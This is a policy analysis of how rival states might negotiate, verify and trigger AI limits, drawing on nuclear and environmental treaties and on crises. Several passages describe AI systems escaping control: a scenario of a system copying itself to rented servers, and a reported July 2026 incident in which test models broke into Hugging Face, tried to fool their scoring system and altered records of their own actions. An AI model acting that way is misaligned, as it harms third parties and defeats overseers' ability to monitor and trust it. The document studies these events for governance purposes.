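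Fixed criteria can also go out of date. If someone invents a training method that the trial did not include, tools that passed may no longer work. The treaty could let its parties reopen the criteria for the next revision after such a discovery, without suspending a cap already in force.

A and B could also give the judgement to an outside body instead of their own inspectors, but they would have to settle its voting rules separately. The attack team at Lucid Computing's site is a small example, since neither the makers of the equipment nor its critics control the results. But a state's most serious objection may rest on an attack that it keeps secret for its own use, which neutral engineers could not test. A state with such a secret might also willingly certify the tools, knowing that it could get past them.

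Joint development might help more than an outside certificate. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. In Cankaya's design, neither side has to trust the other's processors, because each can repeat the calculations on its own processors and compare the results. A country would find it harder to dismiss a tap that its own engineers had helped design and whose results its own chips had confirmed.

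New verification tools can also change what governments are willing to sign. Harack and colleagues say better ways of verifying missiles made possible the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Better tools can persuade a government that hesitates because it fears cheating, but a government that simply wants to keep training larger models will look for another reason to object.

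### Limiting first what states can already check

The parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 reached agreement by leaving out the tests they could not agree how to verify. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been trying since 1958 to ban all nuclear tests. They could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but a small underground explosion was hard to tell from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. In the end they banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and left underground tests legal.

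An AI agreement could follow the same course. A and B might first limit the number of chips in each declared data centre, since inspectors can count them, or they might stop training at those sites and enforce this with slow connections. They would leave the contents of training runs, research into algorithms and small clusters for later. B would get some limits at once, and A could not delay those limits by pointing to flaws in tools that they did not require.

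The comparison is weak in one respect, because the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty needed no inspectors. Satellites can detect a large data centre but not what its chips are computing, so even a modest limit on training requires each country to let the other's people or equipment inside. Without that access, they could check only rules about buildings and power supplies.

A partial limit also moves activity to whatever remains legal. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more nuclear tests after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. The treaty reduced fallout but did not stop either country from developing new warheads, and a ban on all tests did not open for signature until 1996. If A and B capped only the largest training runs, their developers would probably put more effort into algorithms and into reinforcement learning on models they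 already had.

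## Crises and warning shots: how they are meant to work

The talks on a nuclear test ban had dragged on for four years when the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The two countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than ten months later. Some proposals for AI rely on a similar shock, called a warning shot. This is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger to come.

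The incident clause between A and B would apply only once both had signed their treaty. A warning shot can also work where no treaty exists, by making governments want one, but in that case nobody has promised to respond to it.

### From event to agreement

For a crisis to produce an agreement between rivals, six things have to happen:

1. An AI system does serious harm or something alarming.
2. People outside the organisation responsible find out.
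3. Investigators trace the event to AI.
4. Leaders take it as a sign of worse to come, and not as a fault in one product.
5. Rival governments become alarmed at about the same time.
6. They have a workable plan at hand.

Suppose, for illustration, that after an event each of the other five steps has an 80% chance of succeeding if the one before it did. The event would lead to an agreement only about a third of the time. With three separate events, the chance that at least one led to an agreement would be about 70% if their outcomes were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because hostility between two governments that prevented an agreement after the first event could easily prevent one after the third.

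Scher and Thiergart end their report on verification with three short stories about the future, which they consider plausible but do not predict. Only the first goes through all six steps. In the late 2020s, AI systems do much of the work of AI research, and the United States and China have each merged their AI companies into a national project. One system escapes, copies itself to rented servers and attacks critical infrastructure, causing hundreds of deaths. Governments identify the cause, delete every copy and conclude that worse incidents will follow. Each country still fears that the other will race ahead, so they agree to limit the size of new training runs and to verify the limit.

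The story covers the second and third steps only briefly. A government whose national project had just killed hundreds of people would have strong reasons to deny that the system was its own.

In the second story, China threatens war because an American system can do almost all remote work and might start an intelligence explosion. The United States then lets China check that American development is moving slowly. The two governments are alarmed by different things, and the resulting agreement mainly binds the United States. The third story has no crisis, because an aligned superintelligence sets up the monitoring.

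In *Introducing Plan A*, several events together convince the US government that it is losing control, but its analysts keep warning that China would overtake a country that slowed down alone. The president answers that objection by proposing a joint deal. China shares the alarm, and according to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, its leaders also fear what the United States might do to China if the United States built superintelligence first.

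A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would connect the dangers of AI with China. The commenter expected the presidential candidates to compete to offer the simplest answer, and thought a government takeover of the AI companies would be more popular than a treaty. This is a serious objection to the fourth and sixth steps, because voters can be alarmed and still choose a different plan.

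### What earlier crises produced

People who hope for a warning shot often point to past disasters, but the results of those disasters varied widely.

| Event | Agreement | Time between them | What the agreement did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Hotline, June 1963; Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 8 and 10 months | Linked the two capitals directly; banned nuclear tests except underground |
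| Three Mile Island reactor accident, March 1979 | No treaty | – | – |
| Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months | Limited chemicals that destroy ozone |
| Chernobyl reactor accident, April 1986 | Two conventions, September 1986 | 5 months | Required states to report accidents; arranged emergency help |
| COVID-19, a declared global emergency from January 2020 | WHO Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | 64 months | Set rules for preparing for pandemics and sharing medical supplies |

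Chernobyl fits the six steps best. The Soviet government at first kept the accident secret. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden measured unusually high radiation, and Moscow admitted the accident under Swedish pressure. The fallout had an obvious source and had crossed many borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could bring the Soviet and Western blocs together because the Soviet Union was already a member. The agency also had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the year before it had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents.

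Other reactor accidents suggest that severity alone does not determine how governments respond. Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, released very little radiation, and it exposed faults in American rules that the United States could fix by itself. Fukushima, in 2011, had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. The duty to report accidents already existed by then, so governments had no equally obvious gap to fill.

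Three Mile Island still helped in the end, because it led American nuclear companies to create an institute to inspect each other's plants. After Chernobyl, operators around the world copied the idea.

The ozone hole is weaker evidence that warning shots lead to agreements than people often assume. Chemists had warned about the danger in 1974, and governments had signed a framework treaty two months before scientists reported the hole. DuPont, a leading producer of ozone-depleting chemicals, came to support limits because it expected to profit from substitutes. Scientists confirmed the cause of the hole only after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. The discovery probably sped up a negotiation that was already under way.

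The Cuban missile crisis made both leaders want a nuclear test ban, but it did not give them a way to verify a complete one, so underground tests stayed legal. It also strengthened the case in Moscow for building more long-range missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States.

COVID-19 killed millions of people across almost every country, and the World Health Organization (WHO) already existed to coordinate a response. But governments took nearly two years to agree to negotiate a treaty, then more than three years to finish it. The United States and China argued over where the virus came from, while rich countries bought up vaccines for their own citizens. The United States stayed out of the resulting agreement, which gives the WHO no power to enforce it.

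Five conditions seem to have helped in the successful cases: a clear cause, harm across borders, aligned interests, a solution that governments could adopt quickly, and an institution that rivals already belonged to. Chernobyl met all five. But a few famous cases are not enough to establish which conditions are necessary. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, for instance, before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole.

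How quickly countries reached an agreement also depended on what it required. The two quickest agreements created a duty to report accidents and a direct line for messages between two capitals, which resemble the notices and hotlines in the first stages of the AI roadmaps. Moving from notices to a cap on training would be more like agreeing to the Montreal Protocol, which restricted what an industry could produce and took 28 months. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it would double four to seven times during a negotiation that long. Unlike DuPont, which had substitutes for CFCs, AI companies have no equivalent product to sell in place of larger models.

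### Where an AI event could break the chain

If an AI model tries to escape from its developer's servers and fails, nobody abroad will detect it, whereas instruments in Sweden could detect the Chernobyl accident from more than a thousand kilometres away. The developer has the best evidence and often the most to lose by publishing it, since disclosure could bring lawsuits or new limits on its research. Some companies will disclose such attempts anyway, perhaps to build a reputation for caution. But a national project would face less pressure to do so, and its government might classify the evidence.

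An honest developer may also have nothing to disclose. In the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo warns of hidden failures that become obvious only after it is too late. A misaligned system that understands its situation might behave well until it no longer needs to, so the most dangerous systems could be the least likely to give a warning.

A visible disaster may be hard to trace. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, that tested how officials might respond to an unexplained attack. The players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. In the first half, an unknown attacker has hijacked vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States, leaving 26 dead in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI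 agents were responsible and are spreading around the world.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response to China |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Invite China into a broad coalition |
| A rogue AI agent | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking China for help with a rogue agent, so a wrong guess in the first week might rule out the right response a week later. The players still found some measures that made sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

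These exercises have clear limits. According to the report, 17 of the 50 players were current or former US officials, most of the rest were analysts, and none represented the Chinese government. The organisers also told the players who was behind the attack. In a real crisis, advisers might wait months to find out, and Chinese officials might reject the Americans' answer.

A pandemic could be even harder to trace. A virus designed with AI's help may look no different from a natural one. The best evidence might be the designer's conversations with a chatbot, but the chatbot's company may not have kept them, or the designer may have spread the work over several accounts. A designer who ran a downloaded model at home would leave no company records.

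Even when investigators establish that AI was involved, each state can blame the other's recklessness. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign carried out mostly by its model Claude and attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. An American official could conclude that China is the danger, while a Chinese official who doubted the attribution could conclude that American companies release tools they can't control.

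Alarm can also speed up the programmes that caused it. After the campaign, Anthropic argued that the same abilities the hackers had misused made Claude crucial for defence. In every RAND exercise, some players wanted plans for rapidly developing and deploying AI against future cyberattacks. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five plans that players asked for, and none of them is a limit on AI training. The players were responding to an emergency rather than drafting a treaty, but real leaders would be in the same position.

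*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives examples of shocks that overturned American policy, including the attacks of September 11 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. These support the idea that an event can change a government's priorities within days. The direction of the change is less encouraging, since September 11 led to wars and the invasion ended American hopes of stable relations with Moscow.

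In some branches of Plan A's scenario, the alarm leads to a different outcome. In Plan B, as Hamamoto describes it, the president merges the leading American AI companies into one project and refuses to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The United States and China move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president faces pressure either to hand control to AI systems or to escalate towards war.

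Financial pressure would also favour a milder response. In the scenario, the data centres under construction by 2028 cost twice the US military budget. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* quotes the authors as expecting the leading AI companies to strongly oppose the deal and persuade themselves that another strategy was better for everyone. If hospitals and banks already depended on the failed system, a quick repair would look much cheaper than a halt.

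Repeated small events may dull concern. Police drones dropped tear gas on crowds in 2018, and by 2024 small drones were hunting individual soldiers in Ukraine. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. Any of these steps might have shocked people if it had come without the earlier ones. A capability threshold can help by turning a gradual change into an event with a date, but only if governments have agreed on the threshold beforehand.

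Finally, rivals who fear the same thing may still disagree about who should give up what. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a common danger does not settle who keeps the lead or who inspects sites with military links. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, and he expects Washington to find those concessions unacceptable. A crisis might make both governments more willing to compromise, but it could also make the leading country less willing to share what it knows.

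This problem is already visible in American policy. On 8 September 2026, after that summer's incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, the American think tank that quotes him, wants the two governments to discuss the pace of AI development anyway. Even if the next incident frightened Bessent more, his objection would remain unless he also had reason to believe that China would stop.

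### Preparing for a crisis or acting before one

One response to these difficulties is to do as much of the work as possible before the crisis, because a leader with a week to act will probably choose from options that have already been prepared. *Introducing Plan A* presents the scenario for a similar reason. It holds that political change happens in crises and that whoever has a plausible plan ready will shape it.

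Preparation can help with several of the six steps. In all four RAND exercises, players wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI that officials had set up and used before the emergency. The Center for American Progress proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. It also proposes that the two governments define in advance what kind of threat would justify slowing down. The definition may be more useful than the phone, since officials would find it easier to agree on one before either side had an accident to explain away.

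Someone also has to carry out what the leaders agree. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that fragmented bureaucracies can waste moments of political will, particularly in the United States, where senior officials change with each administration. Without agencies that can test models and define thresholds, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process". The IAEA's experts and lawyers did this work after Chernobyl, but no AI body that includes both the United States and China has comparable staff.

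Verification tools are the hardest thing to improvise. If governments agreed on limits within five months of a crisis, as they did after Chernobyl, but only then started developing the tools Plan A requires, they could not properly check those limits for another one to two years. Plan A avoids part of this delay by starting with crude checks. In Hamamoto's account, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents first declare them, and inspectors visit the sites while engineers install devices that detect training.

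The other response is to prohibit superintelligence now, "instead of waiting for another warning shot", as Miotti (2026) urges in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. The difficulties with the chain support his conclusion. A suitable event may never come, or may come when AI systems are already too capable for people to stop. An event large enough to persuade everyone might also kill a great many people, so relying on one means accepting those deaths in order to reach agreement.

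Waiting also gives a skeptical government an easy excuse. After any incident, it can say that the harm was too small, the cause too uncertain or the fault too easy to repair, and that it will act when the evidence is clearer. Each claim may be true, and the government can make the same claims after the next incident.

However, a call to act now does not by itself create the missing political support. Miotti proposed an international cap on training in 2023, and three years later neither the United States nor China has accepted one. People who put their hopes in a crisis can reasonably reply that something has to change those governments' minds. Kokotajlo gives one reason a crisis might do so. Nuclear weapons mainly threaten a country's enemies, but an AI system could turn on the country that built it, so a leading state would have to consider its own safety as well as its rival's.

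Campaigning for immediate prohibition and contingency planning conflict less in practice than their slogans suggest, because a draft treaty and working inspection equipment are useful with or without a disaster. They do compete for politicians' attention, and contingency planning lets politicians put off the large sacrifice that immediate prohibition would require. Governments had already adopted a weak framework treaty on ozone when scientists reported the hole, and they strengthened it two years later.

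## The July 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as a test

An incident in July 2026 offers a way to test whether a warning shot brings governments together. AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No human had told them to. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

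The incident is a good test because three things happened that easily might not have: the victim noticed within days, the company responsible admitted its part, and outside investigators saw some of the records. If governments missed the warning, they therefore can't attribute that to a cover-up.

### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | What people learned |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees AI agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission |
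| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team makes repairs and lets the tests resume, unaware of the wider problem |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an autonomous AI system, but does not know whose model it was |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own models were responsible |
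| 21 July | OpenAI admits this publicly |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that the models also used accounts at four other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account, and outside investigators publish theirs |

For five days, the public knew about the attack but not its source. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had informed law enforcement but could not tell whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a model that anyone can download. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, so no government could have learned the cause from either company before then. An American official who read the disclosure on 16 July might reasonably have suspected China, and a Chinese official might have suspected the United States.

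OpenAI thought it might be a victim when it sent the message of 17 July that Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The company could have known better, since an agent had first reached the internet without permission more than seven weeks earlier. But the people who saw the early signs were not the people who handled the security problem in July.

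Outsiders learned of the incident only because the models attacked a target outside OpenAI. From 13 to 19 July the models returned to OpenAI's networks and gained full control of a group of research computers. If they had stayed inside the company, OpenAI might have made repairs and resumed testing, as it did on 5 July, and foreign governments would have had nothing to respond to.

The explanation also changed after the admission. OpenAI's first statement (2026) described the models as fixated on finding the solutions to a test of hacking ability. Three days later, the company still had not explained how its controls had failed, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was among those asking for far more information.

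METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, then examined about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them. They told Forlini that the agents could already produce the test answers before they attacked Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it, and they altered records of their own actions. This concealment makes their behavior more worrying than a search for answers. OpenAI had asked the two groups to study only 7 to 13 July, so they did not independently check the weeks before or after.

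The incident clause between A and B requires the two states to meet within fourteen days of a serious incident. If the fourteen days had begun with OpenAI's admission, the delegates would have met by 4 August. They would have had OpenAI's early statements and a 23-page report from Hugging Face, which Fortune (2026) covered in July, but not the finding about concealment, which came three weeks later.

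The clause would probably not have applied anyway. It covered only incidents that caused at least 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage, and the July incident killed nobody and exposed a limited amount of private data. A clause based on behaviour, such as an AI system entering another organisation's computers without permission, would have covered it. A threshold based on harm would miss this kind of incident, which matters because of what more capable models might do later.

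### A warning, a security failure or nothing new

Many safety researchers saw the incident as a clear warning. Kahn and Forlini (2026) gathered reactions within a day of OpenAI's admission for *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, pointed out that nobody had intended the attack and that it did real harm. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge doubted that the incident would lead to regulation by itself. He counted it as one of several shocks for American regulators, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown in April how well AI could find security flaws.

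Later evidence supports them. According to Forlini, about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during the main model's training, and that the training reinforced it. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but continued anyway. A few others declined to take part but did not stop the rest.

Others saw a security failure by one firm. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn and Forlini, strongly suspected that OpenAI's testing lab had simply failed to control its models. OpenAI's findings support him too. The company had not applied many of its usual safeguards to these tests. In similar tests it ran later, using the ChatGPT set-up could reduce the models' tendency to break into computer systems more than a hundredfold. The monitoring tools it now uses would have alerted its security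 team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

One could also argue that the incident revealed nothing new. Models have gamed their tests for at least a decade, and Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. Some people also distrust alarming statements from AI companies. Kahn and Forlini observe that admitting a model hacked a company on its own is partly a boast about the model.

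This last reading is the weakest, because most earlier cheating stayed within the test, whereas this time the models broke into a third party's systems. The other two are compatible, since OpenAI's safeguards were poor and its models behaved in a way that made this dangerous.

Which explanation is right matters mainly for who has to act. If the cause was one company's security, American regulators can deal with it without involving China. If any sufficiently capable model might behave this way, every country with a frontier developer has the same problem. OpenAI takes the second view, and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. That is plausible, but it also suits OpenAI because it makes the incident look less like the company's own negligence.

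Before the July incident, some security experts had told Fortune that policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". The United States dealt with the Three Mile Island accident domestically, and no treaty followed. The July incident could easily look like a domestic problem too, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their headquarters in the United States.

Even people who found the incident alarming drew opposite lessons from it. Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, because the American commercial models it tried refused to handle the hackers' commands. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University concluded that American policy should support open models that can compete with Chinese ones. That could speed up the competition with China. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford instead expected governments to restrict open models with strong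 hacking abilities and to do more of the work of cyber defence.

The quickest and most concrete tightening happened inside OpenAI. The company paused some training and wrote a rule for its most severe alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule specifies the measure, the deadline and the people responsible, and it makes pausing the default when staff are uncertain. Governments have produced nothing as exact in response to the incident, though OpenAI can change its rule whenever it likes.

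### Responses in the United States

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called the incident "extremely alarming" and asked for mandatory independent testing, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Kahn and Forlini that the people he had spoken to in Washington were very worried. Leahy's job is to persuade politicians of the danger, so his impression is weaker evidence than a bill or a vote would be.

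Two American policy efforts that could be mistaken for responses to the incident came before OpenAI's admission and followed the alarm over Mythos in April. President Trump issued an order in early June on testing models' hacking abilities, which invited companies to share models voluntarily. In mid-July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering an industry body to set standards.

The government had also been looking closely at one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had delayed its general release until 9 July at the government's request. The attack on Hugging Face began within days. Talks about a public release did not prevent the attack because it came from internal tests, and mainly from a second model that OpenAI never meant to release. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, noted that most AI regulation does not cover how companies use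 models internally.

The most visible later measure was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor might well have noticed that OpenAI's tests lacked its usual monitoring. But the Accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's admission, and by then the government had also seen OpenAI's announcement about Astra and calls for a slowdown from the heads of leading AI companies. The timing alone cannot show which of these influenced the Accord.

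The Accord is an arrangement between Washington and American companies. China has no duties under it and no way to check whether the companies comply. The Accord could still contribute to an international agreement, because auditors and safety teams would produce records that a later treaty could use.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks suggest that the administration mostly favours the reading that blames the developer. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) quoted him in October as saying that the people at the labs "have to accept responsibility". Asked about executives who feared losing control of their models, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down." He wanted "safe acceleration" for the country. Government reviews of new models remained voluntary, though he said the administration could intervene if a company ignored safety concerns.

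### Europe, the United Nations and Beijing

Judging by timing, the clearest European response was the European Commission's support, during September's UN General Assembly, for the declaration calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI. Such testing would be as sensible a reaction to Mythos or Astra as to the Hugging Face incident, so the declaration is better evidence of growing concern than of a response to one event. Volker Türk's call for red lines that month is no clearer a response, because campaigners had made the same demand a year earlier.

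In its public statements that month, Beijing was responding to American executives. On the weekend before 14 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called on AI companies to slow frontier development, and Amodei had argued that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded by criticising fear-mongering and confrontation. Beijing can easily dismiss a call for restraint that also presents China as the threat.

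Guo was more receptive the next day, when a journalist asked how China assessed the risks. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he said countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control". He also cited a new version of China's AI safety framework, published on 14 September. Neither Xinhua report mentions the July incident, so although the two answers show that Beijing was willing to discuss loss of control, they do not show what persuaded it to do so.

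Bessent credits a different event. He told Axios that Kimi, a Chinese AI model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this was part of what "made the Chinese realize that this is a very powerful technology".

This account of Chinese thinking comes from an American official, who has an interest in saying that Chinese models are dangerous. Still, a leak of China's own data would plausibly worry Beijing more than a break-in at an American company. If so, different events alarmed the two governments at about the same time, and each might want rules aimed at the other's models.

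The strongest Chinese warning came in November, in an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The warning about escape would fit the July incident well, but also other events and laboratory experiments. The essay matters mainly because Chinese officials can now cite a party journal when they argue for limits.

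### A near-miss over a Chinese ship

In September, Americans learned of an AI-related event that had directly involved China. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that in the spring, during the war with Iran, the military had circulated an intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with the help of AI. The report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

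The evidence that flawed AI-linked intelligence almost led the US to board a Chinese ship is much thinner than the evidence for the July incident. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and other outlets repeated CNN's story. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) quotes a 1 October article in which the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender acknowledged that no other major outlet had verified the story. Slashdot's headline also misdates the event to September instead of spring. Four sources are enough to take the story seriously, but a rival government could not treat it as an established fact.

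Gebru and Bender complain that the near-miss received far less attention than talk of superintelligence, although it could have led to a war between nuclear powers. They have a point, because the ship incident carried the greater risk of conflict between rivals. It fits less well as a warning shot, because no AI system escaped control. An analyst trusted a bad answer, and other people found the mistake in time.

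The two events call for different remedies. Limits on training would do little to stop an analyst from trusting a chatbot. The November understanding on military decisions would also do little, because humans took part at every stage of the near-miss. A requirement to check AI-assisted intelligence before acting on it would have been more useful, and the two militaries could adopt one without agreeing on anything about frontier AI.

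### What the two governments said together

The closest thing to a joint response is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced after their September summit. Before the summit, Bessent told Curi and Caputo (*Scoop*, 2026) that he was open to discussing "shared risks", and Brown reports that the talks covered uncontrolled AI agents. The July incident was an obvious example of the risk from such agents, so it may well have come up in private.

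Washington and Beijing did not jointly describe the July incident as grounds for a new phase of cooperation in any of the announcements covered here. The Xinhua notice and the AI passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* refer only to incidents in general. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, does not connect the channel with the July incident either. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

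The incident might not have qualified for the new channel. The American proposal covered AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). An intrusion into one company's systems might fall short of that, and the threshold was still unclear after the summit (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

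If the channel had existed in July and American officials had used it as soon as OpenAI identified its models, Beijing would have learned the cause on 20 July, one day before everyone else. A call on 16 July would have been more useful, because Hugging Face could not yet rule out an open model, possibly a Chinese one, and each government could have asked the other whether it recognised the attack.

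## Who decides that a trigger has fired

In July, even a perfect channel for reporting incidents would only have passed on the news of the break-in at Hugging Face. Under a treaty with a phase trigger, someone would then have had to decide whether the break-in started the next phase. American officials might have called it one company's security failure, and Chinese officials might have called it a sign that models were escaping control. The treaty's decision rule would have determined whose view prevailed.

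### Who can force the next phase and who can block it

For A and B, the next phase is the cap on training. They could choose among several rules for starting it.

| Decision rule | Who can force the cap | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic effect | Anyone who can bring about the event | Anyone who can prevent the event or hide it |
| Consensus of A and B | Neither state alone | Either state |
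| Declaration by either state | Either state | Neither state |
| Majority of several states | Any group with more than half the votes | Any group with at least half the votes |
| Expert panel | A majority of the experts | Half of the experts, or a state that withholds the evidence they need |
| Each state judges for itself | Nobody, since each state binds only itself | Each state, for itself |

Having a phase start automatically removes the need for someone to decide that the trigger has fired only if nobody can dispute the trigger, as with a date. If a cap starts when a model scores 80% on a test, the people who run and score the test effectively decide when it starts.

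Requiring consensus protects each state from a cap it no longer wants, but it also lets a state that gains from delay block the decision by withholding its agreement. A majority vote works only with three or more states. With an expert panel, the states argue over appointments instead. If two states each name four experts, the panel may split along national lines, and if they add a ninth, they will fight over who it is.

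If each state judges for itself whether a trigger has fired, the situation is much the same as having no treaty. States also tend to rely on their own judgement when a treaty's procedures fail, because no council can stop a great power from acting on what it believes.

### Different rules for different decisions in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues combine several of these rules in the MIRI draft agreement. A US–Chinese Executive Council is the top body. It sets policy and the budget and appoints the Director-General of the technical body to a four-year term. Other countries may recommend amendments, and the Council may invite them to its debates, but they have no vote.

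The effect of silence depends on the kind of decision. If China does not respond when the technical body changes a definition or threshold, the change stands, because only a veto can stop it. A proposed amendment fails if China does not respond, since it needs the consent of both members. An emergency change also lapses after 30 days if China stays silent. Emergency changes need the Council's active approval to last, perhaps because they take effect before the Council has reviewed them.

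An individual training run above the monitoring threshold needs approval from both countries' inspectors, so either country can stop it before it starts. Once the run is under way, the technical body can order a pause, but any Council member can veto its decisions, and the draft makes no exception for pauses. Read literally, the draft would let China cancel a pause on a Chinese run.

The same difficulty affects inspections. Any party may ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspicious site, but the Council must approve it by consensus. If the United States suspected a secret data centre in China, China would have to vote for the visit. Once the Council approves a visit, inspectors must be given access within 24 hours. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this article, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote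 against it within 12 hours. That makes an inspection much harder to block, although no state asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

A party accused of breaking the MIRI agreement has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council may then rule on the dispute, and can demand more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Such a ruling presumably needs consensus too, so the Council could not find the United States or China in violation without that country's vote, and these procedures would work better against a third country.

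As a last resort, each party to the draft agreement judges for itself whether a trigger has fired. If it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, it may take "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. It should normally try sanctions and the UN Security Council first, but it does not need the Council's permission to act. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and the other parties promise not to retaliate if it is measured. The accuser does not have to prove intent, because under the draft, unauthorised development beyond the agreed limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence.

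The draft therefore provides few steps between a complaint and an attack when the two leading powers accuse each other. The United States could not get a formal ruling against China, yet it could claim a right to disable a Chinese data centre. Scher and colleagues try to make an attack less likely by keeping deadlines short, so that a worried state might wait for an answer. They also give both countries everything the technical body learns, unfiltered, so that any dispute would at least be about the same records.

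### A deal that leaves disputes to the two presidents

As Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A, national governments would keep regulating their own AI companies, and other countries would be able to check on them. The plan has no equivalent of the Executive Council.

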